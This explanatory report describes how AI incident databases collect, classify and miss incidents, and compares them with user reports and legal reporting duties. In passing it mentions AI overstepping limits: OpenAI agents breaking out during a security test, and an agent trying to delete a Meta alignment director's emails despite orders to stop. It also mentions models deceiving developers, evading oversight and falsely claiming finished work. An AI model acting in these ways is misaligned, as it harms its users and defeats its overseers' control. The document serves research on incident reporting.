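Developers who don't want to collect user reports themselves could use AI incident databases instead. These draw mostly on news reports and hold thousands of cases, including harms that no user would report, such as fraud with a cloned voice. But a failure has to become public before anyone can add it, so the databases don't include private failures like the caterer's.

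### How the main collections work

Anyone can submit a published source to the AI Incident Database. Its editors decide whether the source describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one or falls outside the collection. By late September 2026 the numbering had reached 1,697, according to the AI Incident Database's front page. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions:

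1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did the system help cause the harm, so that without it the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way?
4. Was there harm, or a credible chain of events that nearly led to harm?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The caterer's case meets the first four criteria, since she lost money and the editors don't require catastrophic harm. It fails the fifth because nobody has published anything about it. The editors prefer public documents such as court filings, then independent news reports. They use a first-hand social media post only if there is no other direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate the post.

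One incident can have many reports. Editors add a second article, a lawsuit or an apology to the existing entry. If the same system causes similar harm in a similar way on another occasion, they may record a "variant".

The rule on near misses is stricter than the one proposed earlier for user reports. When a robot behaves dangerously, editors count a near miss if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. They also normally leave out wrong chatbot answers that nobody relied on.

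The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is about ten times larger because software compiles it. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models pick out AI incidents, as well as AI hazards, which could plausibly cause harm but haven't yet. Another model summarizes each one, compares the summary with the ten most similar entries and determines whether to merge them. Articles that appear more than four days after the event are likely to become separate entries. The OECD doesn't verify the articles, and when it wrote the overview it was still developing a way for the public to submit incidents.

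The live page of the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026. None of the 16 newest entries described an assistant failing the person using it. Eight were hazards, including a bank chief's warning about job cuts and an argument over whether AI would crash Bitcoin. One entry combined a break-out by OpenAI's agents during a security test with a separate copyright lawsuit. Two others, dated 10 and 11 September, appear to describe the same disclosure by Anthropic.

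AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. On its public form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC asks for the submitter's real name, an email address and a short description. Reviewers check each submission against the repository's criteria. The form suits journalists and campaigners better than users with something embarrassing to report, although AIAAIC promises to keep submissions confidential.

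MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by type of risk and severity of harm. Because the tracker doesn't collect incidents itself, it has the same gaps as the database. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?* warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable.

### What researchers have found in them

The most detailed study of generative AI incidents, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), shows how different incident databases are from a set of user reports. The researchers combined the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two of them trained on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled every disagreement by discussion.

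They linked 301 incidents, or 60 per cent, to the way people had used the system. An incident could have several causes, so the numbers below add up to more than 499.

| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86) |
| Release | 9 | Use the developer did not anticipate (6) |

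Most incidents harmed people who had not chosen to interact with the system, such as the subject of a fake nude image or an editor flooded with machine-written stories. Among failures that harmed the user, hallucination was the most common.

A collection of user reports would miss most cases of malicious use. A fraudster who fools a victim with a cloned voice has no complaint about the software, and the victim never used it. The databases are the better source for these harms, but they are weaker on failures like the caterer's, in which an assistant fails someone using it in good faith.

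Li and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier analysis of 639 reports on AI in general, which found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person interacting with the system. They see this contrast as a sign that generative AI causes harm differently, which is plausible because deepfakes are a product of generative AI. But the earlier study used a language model to classify incidents, so part of the difference may come from the method.

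When a report didn't establish whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. This rule makes sense for a list of possible harms, but it makes the collected incidents look more severe than the evidence shows.

A larger study, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), examined what happened after incidents. It gathered 9,705 entries: 7,027 from the OECD's monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. Each entry was represented by a single news article, and GPT-5-mini found a response to the incident in 6,902 of the articles. At least three-quarters of the entries the study classified included a type of response missing from an existing list of safety measures. These types included court orders,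 compensation, product restrictions and denials.

These proportions describe what companies, courts and journalists make public. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that companies usually keep retraining, engineering fixes and changes to monitoring internal. A developer reading the databases for lessons will therefore read about lawsuits more often than about how similar faults were repaired. In a check of 100 randomly selected articles, a second model judged 86.7 per cent of the extracted statements faithful to the source. Most of the unfaithful statements had dropped a qualification or an attribution, and the errors were concentrated in non-English articles.

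### Hard cases and classification schemes

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the cases they found hardest among roughly the first 750 incidents. Some have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm helped the authorities wrongly accuse families of tax fraud, and editors had to decide whether to record one incident or one for each family. Other harms are spread across a whole society, as when a video site recommends more election-fraud content to people who already doubt the result. In many more cases, the facts about the system are unavailable or lost.

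The most relevant problem for assistants is repetition. When millions of people use the same model, even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of them. The database groups variants because the thousandth identical case gives editors extra work and adds little. But anyone estimating how often a failure happens needs to count the repeats.

Researchers have added several classification schemes to the database. The first in the table comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

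| Scheme | What it records | Coverage | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | The harm, whether it is tangible, and whether it occurred or could have | 214 incidents | Paeth and colleagues describe variation but give no figure |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | What the system was for, how it worked and the technical cause of failure | 188 incidents | No figure |
| MIT's tracker | Type of risk, cause and severity, assigned by a language model | The database's reports | Weighted kappa of 0.31 for harm ratings in the ten-incident pilot described earlier |

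The first two schemes covered less than a third of the incidents when Paeth and colleagues counted. CSET's team reduced disagreement among annotators by revising the definitions and examples, but couldn't eliminate it, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal experiences.

The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme handles missing facts sensibly by having annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and save the passage and reasoning behind their choice. Coders of user reports could do the same when they infer causes without a complete log. However, the scheme covers technical failures, so it doesn't suit incidents such as a deepfake made by a system that worked as designed.

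Public sources often leave out whether an AI incident caused harm. In an older set of CSET classifications, described in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, two annotators independently classified each of 100 incidents. They recorded harm in 41 and a near miss in 15, but could not tell which had occurred in the other 44. A user who fills in a report form can usually provide this information.

### The two sources side by side

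The column on user reports assumes a form like the one proposed earlier.

| | User-reported incidents | Incident databases |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One event, told by the person who experienced it | An event or campaign with one or more articles |
| Threshold of harm | The researchers choose it, and it can be as low as a lost hour | More than ordinary inconvenience in the AI Incident Database; actual or plausible harm in the OECD's monitor |
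| Who is missing | People who didn't notice, didn't know about the form or felt ashamed; most non-users | People whose case never reached a journalist, a court or a public post |
| Verification | Analysts compare the account with the transcript | Editors check the sources in the AI Incident Database; the OECD does not verify the articles |
| Transcript | Usually available if the user agrees | Rare, unless a lawsuit or an article quotes it |
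| Near misses | Included if the form asks for them | The AI Incident Database needs an outside intervention; the OECD mixes near misses with forecasts and warnings |
| Denominator | Known for a panel that shares its chat histories | None |
| Delay | Hours to months | Days for the OECD; weeks to years for the AI Incident Database |
| Languages | Those in which researchers offer the form | Many, but English is overrepresented |

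In one invented case, a letter about a woman's illness went to every tenant in her building. Suppose the assistant confused two address lists, and the same fault affects 50 people in a month.

Thirty of the 50 affected users find out, some from a neighbour and some from their sent mail. Most are too embarrassed to describe it to a stranger or have never heard of the reporting form. Three send reports. One writes only "it messed up my post" and doesn't answer questions. The other two attach transcripts, which show that the assistant picked the wrong list. The collection has usable reports of only two of the 50 cases, but they reveal the cause and allow the developer to reproduce the fault.

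Meanwhile, one of the neighbours tells a local newspaper, which reports that "an AI tool" sent out a tenant's medical details. The OECD's software may add the story within days if Event Registry picks it up and links it to AI. An editor at the AI Incident Database finds it six weeks later and creates an entry that records the harm and the town, but no model, transcript or cause. If a second newspaper covers another of the 50 cases, the editors probably won't link it to the first as a variant, because their guide advises against doing so when the system is unknown.

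### What the news selects

Atherton and McGregor expect their database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They expect it to underrepresent harms to marginalised groups and harms inside private organisations. Li and colleagues add that people may hide unauthorised use of AI at work or school, so it seldom reaches the news even if it is common.

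A user's position can affect press coverage as much as the failure itself does. One entry concerns an agent that reportedly tried to delete Summer Yue's emails despite orders to stop. Yue was a director of AI alignment at Meta, and that irony made the incident newsworthy. Someone outside the field with the same problem would have had more trouble interesting a journalist.

Editors' own research also shapes the collection. Atherton (2026), *AI Incident Roundup*, covers the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. At least 15 are from Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 in the political influence category. AI-generated videos about the election there had led Atherton to search local coverage and work backwards. The search found cases that the international press had mostly ignored, but Kosovo's share of the additions, about a tenth, isn't evidence of the country's share of AI incidents worldwide.

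The same search through old reports explains some very long delays. On 16 September 2026, the database added an article from October 2022 about a Kansas police officer who tracked his wife with a licence-plate reader. By 18 September, it also had a report that Australia's ABC published on 14 August 2026 about an AI medical scribe that falsely recorded that a patient used illegal drugs.

Trends in the databases are therefore hard to interpret. According to the MIT Risk Repository, systems that generate images, voices or video account for about half of reported incidents, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. AI may have become more reliable, but journalists may also have lost interest in ordinary mistakes. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain attention,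 some come and go, and others decline. These are trends in media attention, which may differ from trends in harm.

News coverage can capture the most severe cases better than user reports can. Of the 11 incidents that Atherton grouped under chatbots and risks of self-harm or violence, at least nine involved killings, attacks, threats or suicide. Users who die or plan an attack won't file a report, but police, courts and bereaved families can reveal their conversations.

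Even so, most bad conversations on such subjects leave no public trace. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate that in 2025 the AI Incident Database gained one entry for about every 330,000 conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm that went badly. Many of those conversations may have done no lasting harm, so the estimate doesn't show what share of serious incidents gets reported. It does show that a failure's absence from the database is almost no evidence that it is rare.

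The studies that combine the databases don't measure how much the databases overlap, which would help researchers judge how complete they are. Li and colleagues merged two databases for their set of incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues combined three and left in the duplicates across them, so the 9,705 entries cover a smaller, unknown number of events.

Even a count of shared incidents would not give a reliable total. Suppose that 600 incidents appeared in both the 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database and the 1,478 from AIAAIC. The capture–recapture formula would give a total of 1,200 × 1,478 / 600, or 2,956. But both collections draw on the news, so they are likely to include the same famous cases and miss the same unreported ones. The estimate would therefore be too low even for published incidents, and it would not cover unpublished ones like the caterer's.

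### Legal duties and developers' disclosures

Laws that require companies to report incidents can capture those that never make the news, but these laws are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) observed that nobody had yet implemented AI incident reporting widely.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it, but only 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems. An assistant that writes emails isn't normally high-risk, so Article 55 is more relevant. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose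 models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". That duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce it began a year later.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

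Developers also publish some incidents. CBS News reported that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment. The framework covers models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight.

| Channel | What counts | Can an ordinary user report? |
|---|---|---|
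| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | Not through the companies' channel, but anyone can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Yes, the law requires a channel for the public, but only for these incidents |
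| Developers' disclosures | Whatever the developer chooses to publish | Only through ordinary feedback, with no guarantee of publication |

None of these channels was designed for incidents like the caterer's. Her loss is far below the legal thresholds, and misreporting a batch of emails does not obviously violate the AI Act. California's public channel is also hard to use for the incidents it does cover, because a user would seldom know that a model had deceived its developer.

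Developers' disclosures are the best of these sources for finding causes but also the most selective, because a company decides which incidents to investigate and how to describe them. A framework for misalignment would probably leave out the tenant's wrong notice period.

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting under one classification system, with an agency to investigate incidents. Combining the channels would help fill the gaps in each, since companies hold the logs and users know what happened afterwards. Citizen reporting would still need a lower threshold than mandatory reporting, or it would exclude most of what users have to report.

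### Linking the sources

The simplest way to link user reports with incident databases is to use shared fields. Both can record when the event happened, when somebody discovered it, which system and version were involved, who was harmed and how, and whether the harm was actual or potential. A field for the matching entry in another collection would let researchers count overlaps and avoid counting a developer's disclosure, a news story and a user's report of the same event as three incidents.

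Matching the categories is harder. The table below pairs categories from the earlier examples with the nearest failure types in Li and colleagues' scheme. These pairings are untested extrapolations.

| Category in user reports | Nearest type in Li and colleagues' scheme | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of finished work | Hallucination | The claim was about the assistant's own actions |
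| False statement | Hallucination | Little |
| Action without permission | Failure to comply with contextual norms | The limits the user had set |
| No equivalent | Malicious use | The whole category |

Two of the user categories map to "hallucination" in the broader scheme, so researchers who convert user reports to that scheme can't convert them back. A mapping should therefore state whether each user category is equivalent to, broader than or narrower than its counterpart.

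The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* calls for machine-readable schemes with a unique identifier for each category and, ideally, a mapping to other major schemes. A team could start by mapping its categories to MIT's, which the database already displays. MIT's causal scheme records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arose before or after release. Almost every failure in a collection of user reports would be classified as caused by an AI, unintended and after release. The mapping would make it easy to separate these failures from deepfakes and fraud, but it couldn't replace the team's finer categories.

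Privacy limits what user-report collections and incident databases can share with each other. A research team can't hand over a user's transcript, but with the user's consent it could publish a short, redacted account of a confirmed serious case. Editors could then cite that account to add failures that no journalist had covered to the database.

Researchers can also use database entries to decide what to ask users. The Australian patient had not used the AI scribe herself, but an error like the one in her records can affect anyone whose doctor uses an AI scribe. Researchers could ask 500 patients with AI-transcribed appointments to read their notes and report any false statements. The news story shows that this failure can happen, and the patients' answers would give a first estimate of how often it does.
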